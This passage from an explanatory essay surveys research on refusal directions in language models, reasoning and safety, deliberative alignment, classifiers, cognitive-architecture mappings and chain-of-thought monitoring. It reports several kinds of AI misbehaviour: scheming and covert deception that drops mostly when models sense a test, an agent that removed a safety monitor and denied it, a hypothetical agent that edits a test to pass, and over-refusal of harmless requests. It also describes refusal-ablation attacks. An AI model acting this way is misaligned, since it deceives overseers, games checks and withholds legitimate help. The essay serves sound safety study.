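*r* = average for harmful instructions − average for harmless instructions

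"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that erasing one direction from a model's internal state stopped it from refusing most harmful requests, while adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. The added direction had caused the refusal, even though the model gave a reason for it. A sensible-sounding explanation is therefore weak evidence that a refusal came from reasoning.

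Later work found a more complicated mechanism. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, so an attack can suppress a refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and found that each had its own direction. But steering along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusing when the model should and refusing when it shouldn't. The paper attributes this to a core shared by all the categories, with other features affecting the style of the refusal.

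### When does a reasoning model decide?

A chat model without a chain of thought has to commit to answering or refusing in its first few words, while a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens first. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether this reasoning affects refusals. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five chains of thought for each prompt, and then sampled five answers from each chain. If the decision were fixed before the reasoning began, answers from different chains would be as consistent as answers from the same chain. In all four models, answers from the same chain were substantially more consistent, so the reasoning did affect refusals.

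The researchers then took prompts for which different chains of thought led to different outcomes, and looked for the sentences responsible. In a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the outcome often depended on the first sentence. For a request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when the first sentence presented the question as something the model was trying to work out, and 0 when it said that someone was asking the question, over 15 runs each. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the outcome emerged more gradually.

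Erasing a refusal direction increased compliance with harmful requests in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in chat models. It also typically cut scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal is apparently harder to separate from other abilities in reasoning models than in chat models.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that whether a model will refuse is largely settled before the first sentence of its reasoning. They trained a probe on the internal vector at the first token of the reasoning. It predicted whether four models would eventually refuse with a score of 0.84 to 0.95 (chance is 0.5). The token itself was a poor predictor, so the information was in the model's internal state.

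They also cut each chain of thought after its first 20% and sampled several answers from that point. If a share *q* of the answers are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

4*q*(1 − *q*)

which is 1 for an even split and 0.19 if 95% of the answers agree. The average was below 0.2 for every model. Only 15% to 34% of chains ever changed sides, moving from sentences that favoured refusing to sentences that favoured complying, or the reverse. Between 71% and 92% of these changes had no significant effect on the answer. When a change did have an effect, it nearly always moved the answer in the direction that the text implied.

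These findings are compatible with Yamaguchi's, because Yamaguchi and colleagues searched for the decisive sentences only in prompts where the chain of thought made the difference, whereas Ri and colleagues averaged over many prompts, some of them easy. Immediately refusing a plain request for help with a murder is fine. The identity theft case is more worrying because the two openings meant nearly the same thing but led to different outcomes, so the model was responding to wording rather than comparing what would happen if it helped or refused.

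### Teaching a model to consult the policy

OpenAI tried to make safety depend on reasoning by design. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method it used for o1 and its successors. Developers had previously used written policies to label good and bad answers, and a model had to infer the policies from the labels. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policies in several steps:

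1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. The model receives a prompt together with the policy for that type of request. It writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, and then an answer.
3. A second model, which can also see the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on what remains, so the model has to learn to recall the policy and reason about it.
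5. Reinforcement learning makes the reasoning more effective, with the second model again providing scores.

Nobody has to write example answers by hand. The model first works with a support and then learns to do without it, as with the scaffolds that training internalised, but here it still writes out its reasoning.

According to OpenAI, o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. In a published example, a user disguised a request for help evading the police with a simple cipher. The model decoded it, recalled the policy on wrongdoing and refused. A reflex that depended on the surface wording would probably not have caught the request. Much of the model's reasoning trace only matches the request to a category, which needn't be deliberation. The trace is closer to deliberation where the model considers doing what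 the user asked and concludes that this would mean giving instructions for wrongdoing. Because o1 differed from the other models in many ways, we can't tell from this comparison how much of its advantage came from reasoning about policies.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, applied a version of the method to open models, using seven reasoning models as teachers and six smaller models as students. The students learned to reason about safety but kept some unsafe tendencies from before the training. In many cases where a student gave a harmful answer, more than half of its eight attempts at the same prompt were safe. The student's internal state was also closer to that of its original version after unsafe answers than after safe ones. Picking the attempt whose internal state was least similar to the original's reduced successful attacks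 by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. The new reasoning seems to compete with older dispositions, and chance can determine which prevails.

### The test for covert behaviour

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, also applied the method to covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The researchers trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short list of principles before acting. The first prohibits covert actions and strategic deception.

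Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Different researchers had built these environments separately from the training environments, and the reasoning hypothesis predicts improvement on such unfamiliar tasks. However, on conversations that resembled ordinary use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable.

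The models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. They became more aware of being evaluated after this training, and also after ordinary reinforcement learning unrelated to deception. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being evaluated from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they added such remarks. This is good evidence that the written reasoning affected what the models did. But the models may sometimes have avoided covert actions because they thought they were being tested, rather than because they thought they shouldn't deceive anyone, and the first reason gives no protection outside a test.

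Two other principles on the list differ in how much reasoning they require. One is that no rationalisation can override the prohibition. To follow it, the model would have to detect that it was arguing itself into an exception and discount the argument, which is meta-management. The other is that the model should treat any uncertain case as a violation. This works more like a reflex with a low threshold, since the model can stop without resolving the uncertainty.

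### The same model with reasoning on and off

Some models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family, let the user turn reasoning off, which allows a more direct comparison than one between o1 and its competitors. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports the share of harmful answers that three of these models gave to 2,000 harmful requests:

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
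| 8 billion parameters | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 14 billion parameters | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| 32 billion parameters | 30.9% | 41.5% |

The paper suggests that reasoning gives a model more chances to justify an unsafe answer. *SafeRBench* (2025), however, found that within the same model family, reasoning made the smallest model and the 235-billion-parameter model riskier but made mid-sized models safer and more likely to refuse. The two papers used different tests, and neither result is likely to hold for all models.

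Reasoning can also correct a mistaken refusal. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. In three of the four models, reasoning led to fewer refusals of harmless requests but more harmful answers. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose training included deliberative alignment, it led to more refusals of harmless requests but fewer harmful answers. Reasoning mostly shifted the threshold for refusing in these models, and did little to help them distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

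Training a model to refuse without any reasoning can make it refuse many harmless requests. *ThinkSafe* (2026) tested a method that trains models to refuse harmful requests immediately after a fixed piece of text. The smallest Qwen3 model trained this way refused 83.6% of a set of harmless prompts.

All such comparisons may understate the effect of reasoning, whether good or bad, because turning reasoning off doesn't remove it completely. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on competition mathematics problems with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on.

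### Classifiers and probes as alarms

A model's tendency to refuse is an imperfect alarm in Sloman's sense, because it belongs to the process it would have to interrupt. A separate classifier model is a closer match. It checks requests and answers as they appear and can halt an answer partway through. A probe on the main model's internal vectors can do the same job with less computation. Both can stay on all the time, and they recognise patterns without reasoning.

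*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a probe could work even after the model has begun a harmful answer. The researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn into the middle of its output, then read the internal vectors at those positions. Harmfulness was much easier to detect there than at the surrounding tokens, and detection became easier as the answer grew longer. So a model can continue a harmful answer while its internal state contains the information an outside process would need to stop it.

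False alarms are the main cost. Anthropic reported in 2025 that classifiers had greatly reduced successful attacks on one of its models, while increasing refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. That is a small increase, but dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 0.38% of the rest. The share of stopped requests that are really dangerous is

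(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.0038) ≈ 2.4%

Out of a million requests, the classifier would stop 95 dangerous ones and about 3,800 harmless ones. The harmless ones would come disproportionately from people such as nurses and security researchers, whose ordinary work involves requests that resemble dangerous ones. A higher threshold would block fewer harmless requests but miss more dangerous ones.

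An alarm can prompt a more careful look instead of ending the answer. SafeRemind, one of the defences that Ri and colleagues tested, is meant to do this by inserting a safety reminder into the reasoning when the model's uncertainty suggests that it is about to settle on an answer. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered and the percentage of harmless requests that it refused.

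| Model | Harmful answered, before | Harmful answered, with reminders | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 | 80.8 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 | 32.5 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 | 33.3 | 38.5 | 70.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 | 21.3 | 44.9 | 49.2 |

The reminders made every model refuse more requests of both kinds. They didn't make Olmo, at least, consider requests more carefully, since its chains of thought changed sides an average of 0.30 times with the reminders and 1.43 times without them. A separate reviewer with more information about the user might do better, but it would add delay and expense.

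The agent must also be unable to remove or disable the alarm. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an October 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Rules that come with reasons

A model that understood why a rule exists might avoid some false alarms and handle cases the rule doesn't mention. This is part of the thinking behind the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version organises its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. According to Constantin, OpenAI acknowledges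 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document and is testing new ways to teach them the values.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in practice. He still sees it as a set of rules for action, unlike Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character. He also objects that in many of the new examples, several considerations support the same answer. This would be a weakness in training data, because if honesty, safety and the user's wishes all favour one reply, a model can learn the reply without learning which reason matters. Examples in which the reasons conflict would teach it more.

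The document, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also says that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task shows signs of being an evaluation. A model that consistently followed this rule would avoid causing damage whether or not it recognised a test. But a test alone couldn't show that a model followed the rule, because a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would produce the same result.

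Experimenters could test whether a model uses a reason by changing whether the reason applies. Suppose a pharmacy trains its assistant never to state a dose for a child, because it can't check the child's weight. The experimenters then connect the assistant to records that contain the weight. A model that relies on the reason should either answer or ask whether the rule still holds, while a model with a reflex will refuse as before. The experimenters could also ask for a dog's dose, which the rule doesn't cover but which depends just as much on weight. A model that relies on the reason should ask for the dog's weight before it answers.

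### Between recognising harm and refusing

Some reasoning models recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track models' inclination to refuse as they reasoned. In models with poor safety records, the inclination stayed about as high as in safer models through much of the reasoning, then dropped abruptly in the last few tokens before the answer. Safer models showed little or no drop.

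In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs with ordinary chat models from the same families. The internal signal for refusal was similar in both while they read a harmful request, but it fell sharply in the reasoning models at the first token of their reasoning, which was nearly always a word like "Okay". Replacing that word with "Safety" reduced harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in a 7-billion-parameter one.

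They then trained a special token for that position, which reduced the rates of harmful answers further, to 2.2% and 4.8%. But over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 11.6% in the larger model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the smaller one. The position mattered, because a token trained the same way but placed at the start of the prompt left the larger model's rate of harmful answers at 41.9%.

The two papers disagree about where the signal disappears, perhaps because they measured it differently. Yang and colleagues used directions from the related chat models, while *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* trained its own probe. But both found that the signal disappears as the model moves from one stage to the next, either from reading to reasoning or from reasoning to answering. This is consistent with Zhao's finding that recognising harm and refusing are separate.

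Safety dispositions therefore seem to involve both reactive and deliberative processes. In the models that researchers have examined, fast, reactive recognition usually settles the outcome, though reasoning can change it in borderline cases or after training on policies. Most of this evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the balance may be different in the largest commercial models. The handover between the two processes can also fail, and this needs a different remedy. More training on policies may help a model that doesn't recognise a harmful request, but a model that recognises one and still complies has to learn to act on that recognition.

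## Is the mapping illuminating or forced?

Separating the recognition of harm from control over the answer helps explain why a model can identify a dangerous request and still comply. This supports sorting processes by what they do, as Sloman did. But the researchers who found that gap used probes and interventions, and didn't need his terms. The mapping is forced if the three layers only rename such findings, and illuminating if it can show that an apparent layer isn't one or suggest an experiment that people would otherwise have missed.

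### A test for comparing architectures

In July 2026, Fan and Lan compared ten older families of cognitive architecture, including Soar, Clarion and MIDCA, with eight general frameworks for building agents and 42 more specialised systems. Their test accepts a correspondence only if the parts match, the control links between them match, and at least one invariant (a property that the original mechanism depends on) is preserved. In a fire alarm, for example, the parts include a smoke detector and a bell, the control link makes the bell ring when there is smoke, and one invariant is that the alarm works when no one is watching. Shared names, similar diagrams and similar outputs don't count as evidence.

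Four unranked codes describe the kind of relation between a modern system and an older architecture; the depth of the relation is recorded separately. E1 means that the modern system's developers name the older architecture as their source. E2 means that the modern system has corresponding state and control, and E3 that it solves the same control problem with a different internal organisation. E4 means that the two have a similar structure but nobody has found evidence of borrowing.

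Depth runs from D0 to D4. For the hotel's coding agent, the grades for a "reflection" component would look like this:

- D0: The agent has a component with that name and nothing more.
- D1: The scaffold can call an operation that criticises the agent's work.
- D2: The scaffold keeps the criticisms as explicit records with a defined place in the system.
- D3: A certain kind of criticism automatically makes the agent stop or change course.
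- D4: The results of past interventions change when or how the agent intervenes in future.

Fan and Lan think systems often stay at D2 because the component with the information lacks the authority to act on it. Their explanation fits the refusal failures well.

They also give four rules for telling a mechanism from its lookalike:

- A message bus carries messages between components. It isn't a global workspace, an older design for sharing attention, unless messages compete for limited space and the winner goes out to all the components.
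- A checkpoint saves an agent's state. It doesn't do what Soar does at an impasse unless a specific type of failure opens a separate subproblem.
- A handoff passes a task to another agent. It isn't an intention in the sense used in belief-desire-intention architectures unless the commitment lasts and has rules for when to reconsider it.
- A guardrail blocks an action. It isn't meta-control of MIDCA's kind unless it diagnoses what went wrong and can change the method in use.

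By these standards, nine of the ten older families have at least one modern counterpart at D3 or D4, which is more than a sceptic might expect. The exception is Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program from the 1970s whose modules worked on a shared partial solution. But the best modern counterparts to MIDCA learn only between trials. One, for example, searches for a better workflow after seeing how the last one scored. Fan and Lan found no system in which a diagnosis made during a run could replace the planner or the stopping rule. Dahal and colleagues' Meta-Reasoning Agent, which wasn't among the 42, comes closer because its controller can abandon an approach partway through.

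These grades are provisional. Only one person assigned them, so nobody knows how often a second coder would agree. Each grade is also based on the deepest example found for that mechanism, so the grades are weak evidence about ordinary agents.

### The test applied to the three layers

The same test can apply to CogAff, though it isn't one of the ten architectures. The invariants come from Sloman's definitions: a reactive process must not compare alternatives, a deliberative comparison must determine the choice, meta-management must change the deliberation because of what it has diagnosed, and an alarm must be able to interrupt a process without that process's cooperation.

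| Proposed correspondence | Do the parts match? | Does the control link match? | Does the invariant survive? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass as reactive | Yes | Yes: input leads directly to a prediction | Probably, though planned rhymes strain it | Passes for now |
| Chain of thought as deliberative | Yes: text can describe alternatives | Sometimes: changing the text changes the answer on some tasks | Only where the comparison settles the choice | Passes case by case |
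| Reflection loop as meta-management | Partly: the critic usually describes a draft, not the reasoning behind it | Yes: criticism leads to revision | Rarely: the method of reasoning stays the same | Mostly fails; it is usually management |
| Memory module as a layer | No: all three layers use memory | Depends on what a retrieved note changes | No invariant of its own | Fails |
| Orchestrator as meta-management | Yes, if it keeps a record of progress | Partly: it can replace a plan, usually between steps | Partly: a diagnosis changes the plan more often than the method | Partial |
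| Thinking budget as meta-management | No for a fixed limit; yes for a controller that reads the reasoning | Yes: it can end or prolong reasoning | No for a fixed limit; partly for a controller | A fixed limit fails; a controller is partial |
| Robot tiers as reactive and deliberative | Yes for the fast tier; unproven for the slow one | Yes: the slow tier directs the fast one while both run | Unproven: a slow tier need not compare anything | Half passes |
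| Refusal as an alarm | Yes: the model recognises signs of harm | Weakly: mostly in the first few words | No: it belongs to the process it has to interrupt | Fails; a separate classifier passes |

Nobody has checked these gradings independently either, and a second reader might well change some of them. But it's fairly clear that the parts usually match, at least roughly, and that most of the failures come in the last two tests. We'd expect this if people had drawn the mapping by looking at components, since a critic looks like a monitor and a slow model looks like a thinker.

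I think assigning each component to its own layer is forced. Sloman's definitions are more useful as questions about a process in a particular run. They distinguish a fixed token limit from a controller that reads the reasoning, and a model's own refusals from an outside classifier, although developers might group each pair together.

### One network in every role

A critic could object that the mapping fails because Sloman's layers must be separate mechanisms, whereas one network produces the plan, the criticism and the final answer.

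Sloman (2001), in *Evolvable Biologically Plausible Visual Architectures*, says that an architecture with reactive, deliberative and meta-management layers need not correspond in any simple way to the brain's anatomy or a computer's hardware. It is a virtual machine in the programmer's sense, like the one that lets the same Java program run on very different computers. Sloman considers virtual machines real because they do things, such as controlling a chemical plant. A planner and a critic that share a language model's weights can therefore be different processes, just as a spreadsheet and a chess program are when they share a processor.

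This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that a trained network contains the layers. Researchers still have to establish that by experiment. If the hotel's agent has a process that monitors its repairs, something in its text or internal vectors should represent whether the repairs are working, and changing that representation should change what the agent does next.

The comparison with a processor also fails in one respect. A planner and a critic can make the same mistakes because they share weights, which doesn't happen when two programs share a processor.

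The schema fits language models rather well on one point. In the same paper, Sloman says that the upper layers can't directly rewrite the reactive layer but can change it indirectly through training, as when a learner driver follows instructions until the skill becomes automatic. Similarly, a chain of thought can't edit the weights that produce it, but training on its results can teach the model to respond quickly without writing out the steps. However, a developer usually arranges this training, whereas the driver arranges her own practice.

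### Taking turns

A stronger objection is that a basic agent alternates between the model and its tools, whereas Sloman's layers run at the same time.

Part of the reply is that concurrent processes can take turns on one processor, as Sloman allowed. Sloman also recalls that early AI was too slow for concurrency, because a robot that needs 20 minutes to find the rim of a teacup in an image can't perceive and act at the same time. A large model that takes many seconds to choose each movement has a similar problem, which faster hardware could reduce without changing the design.

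But an operating system can also pause one program to deal with another. A scaffold could similarly stop a model after any token, add an urgent message and let it resume, since the text so far preserves most of what the model needs to continue. Many scaffolds instead wait for the call to finish, and the interruption experiments found that models sometimes handled new information badly when it arrived late in their reasoning.

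Sloman's group also separated processes in a way most agents don't. Their toolkit, SimAgent, could give each subsystem its own working memory, and a single rule could read from one memory and write to another. Sloman calls this crucial for implementing meta-management. But when a model criticises itself within one chain of thought, the monitor and the process it monitors share the same text.

So the objection succeeds against the simplest agents. It is weaker against robots with two tiers, and against scaffolds with a monitor that reads the reasoning as the model writes it.

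### What the labels bring with them

Words like "reflection" and "deliberation" come from descriptions of people, so they can lead readers to expect the rest of a person. Such terms may also explain little, since researchers apply the popular labels "System 1" and "System 2", for fast and slow thinking, to language models inconsistently. Roitman calls large language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text one token at a time and can reason in steps. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, say that the same models can be considered "System 1 machines by design" because they are neural networks that learn statistical associations. Van Duijn and colleagues use the labels in two ways. In one passage, a direct answer is System 1 and step-by-step reasoning is System 2, while in another, the model is System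 1 and its tools supply System 2.

Each of these writers has picked a different feature from the psychologists' list, so they don't disagree about any fact. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) defends the looser usage. It concedes that human System 2 thinking is far deeper than the methods it studies, but argues that "System 2 thinking" can still be a useful umbrella term, much as "learning" is. That seems reasonable for grouping methods, but it gives no reason to think that the methods share a mechanism with each other or with people.

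Roitman recounts that psychologists have doubted the two systems even in humans. Magda Osman argued that the evidence fits a single system whose representations vary by degree. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected that the supposed features of each system don't always occur together in experiments, so a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer proposed that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, and differ in how complex and accessible those rules are.

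Keren and Schul's objection does little to undermine Sloman's layers, because he defined them by what a process does rather than by a set of features. His definition allows for slow reactive processes, which some robots seem to have. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's proposal is also compatible with his schema, since he thought deliberation had to run on reactive machinery. Osman's point applies better. Sloman insisted that there are many designs between a reflex and full deliberation, so a mapping with only three categories will misdescribe some of them.

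The criticism applies most strongly to inferences from one feature to another. A model that writes for two minutes is slow, but that doesn't show that it compared alternatives, was careful, or can accurately report why it produced its answer. People can fail at this last task too. Roitman describes early experiments by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans in which subjects made choices on a logic puzzle for superficial reasons, then gave sensible-sounding justifications that had played no part in those choices. The human comparison is useful here because it warns against trusting a written explanation.

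Abramski and colleagues tested whether part of the human pattern also appears in language models. Using about 12,000 cue words, they built one network from free associations to represent System 1 and two from definitions and categories to represent System 2. In the human data, the networks had distinct structures, and gender stereotypes were weaker in the System 2 networks. In data from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the structures weren't all distinct, and the strength of the stereotypes didn't vary consistently with structure.

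This result is a reason not to assume that anything resembling System 2 will restrain bias in a model. But the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database compiled by experts, while the models wrote theirs on request, so some of the difference may come from editing. The experiment also tests stored associations between words, so it can't show what a model does while reasoning.

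### Could any system be made to fit?

Calling an agent "an instance of CogAff" rules out almost nothing, because any of CogAff's boxes may be empty. A thermostat would qualify, with only a reactive layer. Sloman admits that how finely to divide the layers is also partly a matter of taste. Some researchers separate reflexes from other reactions, and Marvin Minsky preferred to split the top layer.

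A schema can be this permissive and a claim about a particular system can still be wrong. Sloman used his schema to reject designs that only looked like his. The "triune brain" architecture has three levels that resemble his on paper, but information goes up to the top and back down along a single path. Rodney Brooks's robots also had several layers, but Sloman counted all of them as reactive. An agent drawn as a worker, a planner and a reviewer stacked on top of one another could work in either of these ways.

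Fan and Lan's review shows how a claim of this kind can turn out to be wrong. Fan and Lan listed six combinations of mechanisms that older architectures specified and modern agents seemed to lack. One combination was choosing stored skills, checking each step, making limited repairs and returning to general planning if the repairs failed. They then found that a system called GraSP already did all of this, so they removed the combination from the list.

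A defender of the three layers has to accept that some classifications are wrong. If a chain of thought that compares options turns out not to affect the answer, the defender can relabel it as reactive and claim that the schema still works. Relabeling is harmless only if the defender also draws a testable prediction from the new label, such as that editing the comparison won't change the model's choice in the next hundred runs.

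### Does it predict anything?

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested a prediction from two-system theory on shopping agents that operate websites through the screen, as a person would. A nudge changes how a site presents options to steer people without removing any choice. In theory, a preselected option works automatically because keeping it takes no thought, while information about what other customers like works only on someone who thinks about it. The researchers therefore predicted that more reasoning would weaken the first nudge and strengthen the second.

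The researchers ran 3,600 agents on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half with reasoning off and half with it set to high. Each agent bought six items from a simulated grocery shop, choosing between two products each time. A third of the agents saw no nudge, a third found one product already selected, and a third saw one product marked as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they nudged agents towards, so an agent unaffected by the nudge would pick that product half the time.

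Without a nudge, agents chose the product about 50% of the time. When it was preselected, they chose it 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% with reasoning on. When it had the satisfaction label, they chose it 96% of the time with reasoning off and 98% with reasoning on. Reasoning therefore reduced the effect of preselection and increased the effect of the label, as predicted. Predicting these two opposite effects is a better test of the theory than predicting that reasoning makes agents more rational.

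The effect of reasoning varied widely between the models behind these averages. Reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, which is no higher than chance, but had a weaker effect on the smaller Gemini model. It raised the rate at which GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label from 91% to 99%, but produced no such increase in the full GPT-5.4. In some conditions no increase was possible, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the satisfaction label every time at both reasoning settings.

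The result also has a simpler explanation that doesn't require two systems. An agent that reasons more may just be using the evidence better. It would then give more weight to a high satisfaction rating, which is relevant evidence about a product, and less to a preselected box, which is poor evidence.

Halimeh and colleagues claim only that the parallel with human thought is "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning that it concerns inputs and outputs, not what happens in between. They checked the two settings with a letter-counting task, on which accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3% with reasoning. This shows that the high setting helps with work that takes several steps, but not that the agents deliberated in Sloman's sense, because counting letters doesn't involve comparing alternatives. In the experiment on people that the researchers adapted, a taste for effortful thinking made only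 a weak and inconsistent difference, and the supposedly human pattern was clearer in the models.

Sloman's definitions suggest a sharper version of the test. Suppose the label adds that the satisfaction rating comes from only two customers. If an agent's comparison of the options determines its choice, the agent should now give the rating much less weight, and should follow it again if an experimenter changes "two" to "two thousand" in its reasoning. An agent that merely responds to words of praise should follow the label either way. Turning reasoning on or off can't distinguish between these two kinds of agent.

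The schema also leads to a prediction about critics that seems less obvious. Suppose one version of the hotel's agent has an excellent critic that sees only finished repairs, and another has a monitor that is a worse judge of code but can read the agent's reasoning and interrupt it. The agent with the critic should let fewer bad repairs through, but the one with the monitor should spend less time repeating a hopeless method. If the agent with the critic did better on both measures, the distinction between management and meta-management would matter less for agents than Sloman's account implies.

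### Humans, apes and current AI

Beaudoin uses the architectural approach more broadly, to compare humans, great apes and present-day AI. His luccogzest essay gives each a star rating on a long list of properties, including working memory, narrative, explanation, management, meta-management, motivation and social commitment. He calls the ratings qualitative judgements and describes those for AI as "especially provisional". They aren't measurements on a common scale, and he doesn't add them up.

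Beaudoin grants that AI exceeds people at many tasks, such as search and some kinds of calculation. He thinks the most important differences are in how abilities combine and persist. An AI system can write a good story, but it generally has no continuing life that the story could help it make sense of. It can produce an excellent explanation, but a person who explains something to herself may find a gap in her understanding, change how she studies and still be working differently a year later. Great apes learn throughout their lives too. People also design their own practice, seek out critics and try to become better at learning. Beaudoin doesn't regard any of these differences as permanent, and expects that artificial systems may acquire more of these properties.

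The comparison is weak evidence because it rests on one person's judgement and because "contemporary AI" covers both a bare chatbot and an agent with years of stored notes. It is useful for showing how much the three-layer mapping leaves out. Sloman named the schema CogAff because it was meant to cover affect as well as cognition, but attempts to match agents with its layers usually deal only with cognition.

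Motivation is the clearest omission. In Beaudoin's account, a motive's insistence is its power to seize attention, which can differ from its importance. Someone who has lost her passport may keep thinking about it through a meeting that matters more. An agent's list of unfinished jobs cannot seize attention on its own.

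## What does the mapping imply for monitoring and oversight?

An agent that can't interrupt itself depends on something else to interrupt it, such as a program, another model or a person. They need evidence of a problem before they can step in, and what evidence they have depends on where in the agent the problem occurs.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests new models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

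### What an overseer can see

Suppose the hotel's agent gives up on fixing its function and changes the test to expect −28 nights. The test now passes, and the next guest gets an incorrect bill. An overseer could look for evidence of this in four places.

| Where the overseer looks | What might reveal the change | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Internal vectors in a forward pass | A probe's warning that the agent is about to edit the test | Access to the model's internals, or a probe trained for this behaviour |
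| Chain of thought | "It would be easier to change the test" | Any reason the model didn't write down |
| The scaffold's messages and logs | A request to edit the test file, just after four failed repairs | The reason for the request |
| Actions in the world | The altered test, and later the bill | Any warning before the change |

The model's text, its vectors and the log of its requests don't correspond to Sloman's layers. A comparison of two repairs may be partly in the text and partly in the vectors, and the log records reactive requests alongside deliberative ones.

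*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly monitor agents by reviewing their tool calls and outputs, their chain of thought, or both. The chain of thought is valuable partly because it comes before the action. Before the agent changes the test, it writes that doing so would be easier, so a monitor has time to block the edit. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

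### Herd's case for readable agents

Some researchers expected agents built from language models to be unusually easy to oversee. Seth Herd, who had studied executive function for about 20 years, argued this in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023). Executive function is the brain's ability to direct its own thinking. It covers much of what Sloman calls meta-management, including breaking out of unproductive loops. Herd thought a language model alone had little or none of it, and that the user supplied it by writing a prompt, judging the answer and trying again.

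In agents such as AutoGPT, from 2023, a script has the model divide the user's goal into subgoals and work on one of them, then calls the model again to judge whether it succeeded. The goal, plan and verdict are in English, so an overseer can read them, and the script can pause between steps. Herd suggested that a script could also put ethical goals into the context window often enough to keep guiding the agent, and request direction from a person when needed.

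This argument requires the important deliberation to occur in the text, and the script to control what happens next. Herd recognised a threat to the first requirement, because the cost of calling large models might push developers towards processing that isn't in natural language. Much of the deliberation has turned out to be in language, but the second requirement has weakened. Herd assumed that a model without a script had one forward pass in which to make a decision, whereas reasoning models now plan, check and change course within a single call, without the script intervening between steps.

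### An opportunity that may not last

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) that systems that think in human language give overseers a unique chance to detect an intent to misbehave. The team included researchers from the rival companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as well as from UK AISI and several independent groups. They warned that monitoring a model's reasoning would miss some misbehaviour, so developers should use it alongside other safety methods. Because the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile, they also asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

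To find out whether monitorability is declining, researchers need a way to measure it. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), the OpenAI paper behind that company's evaluations, uses

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

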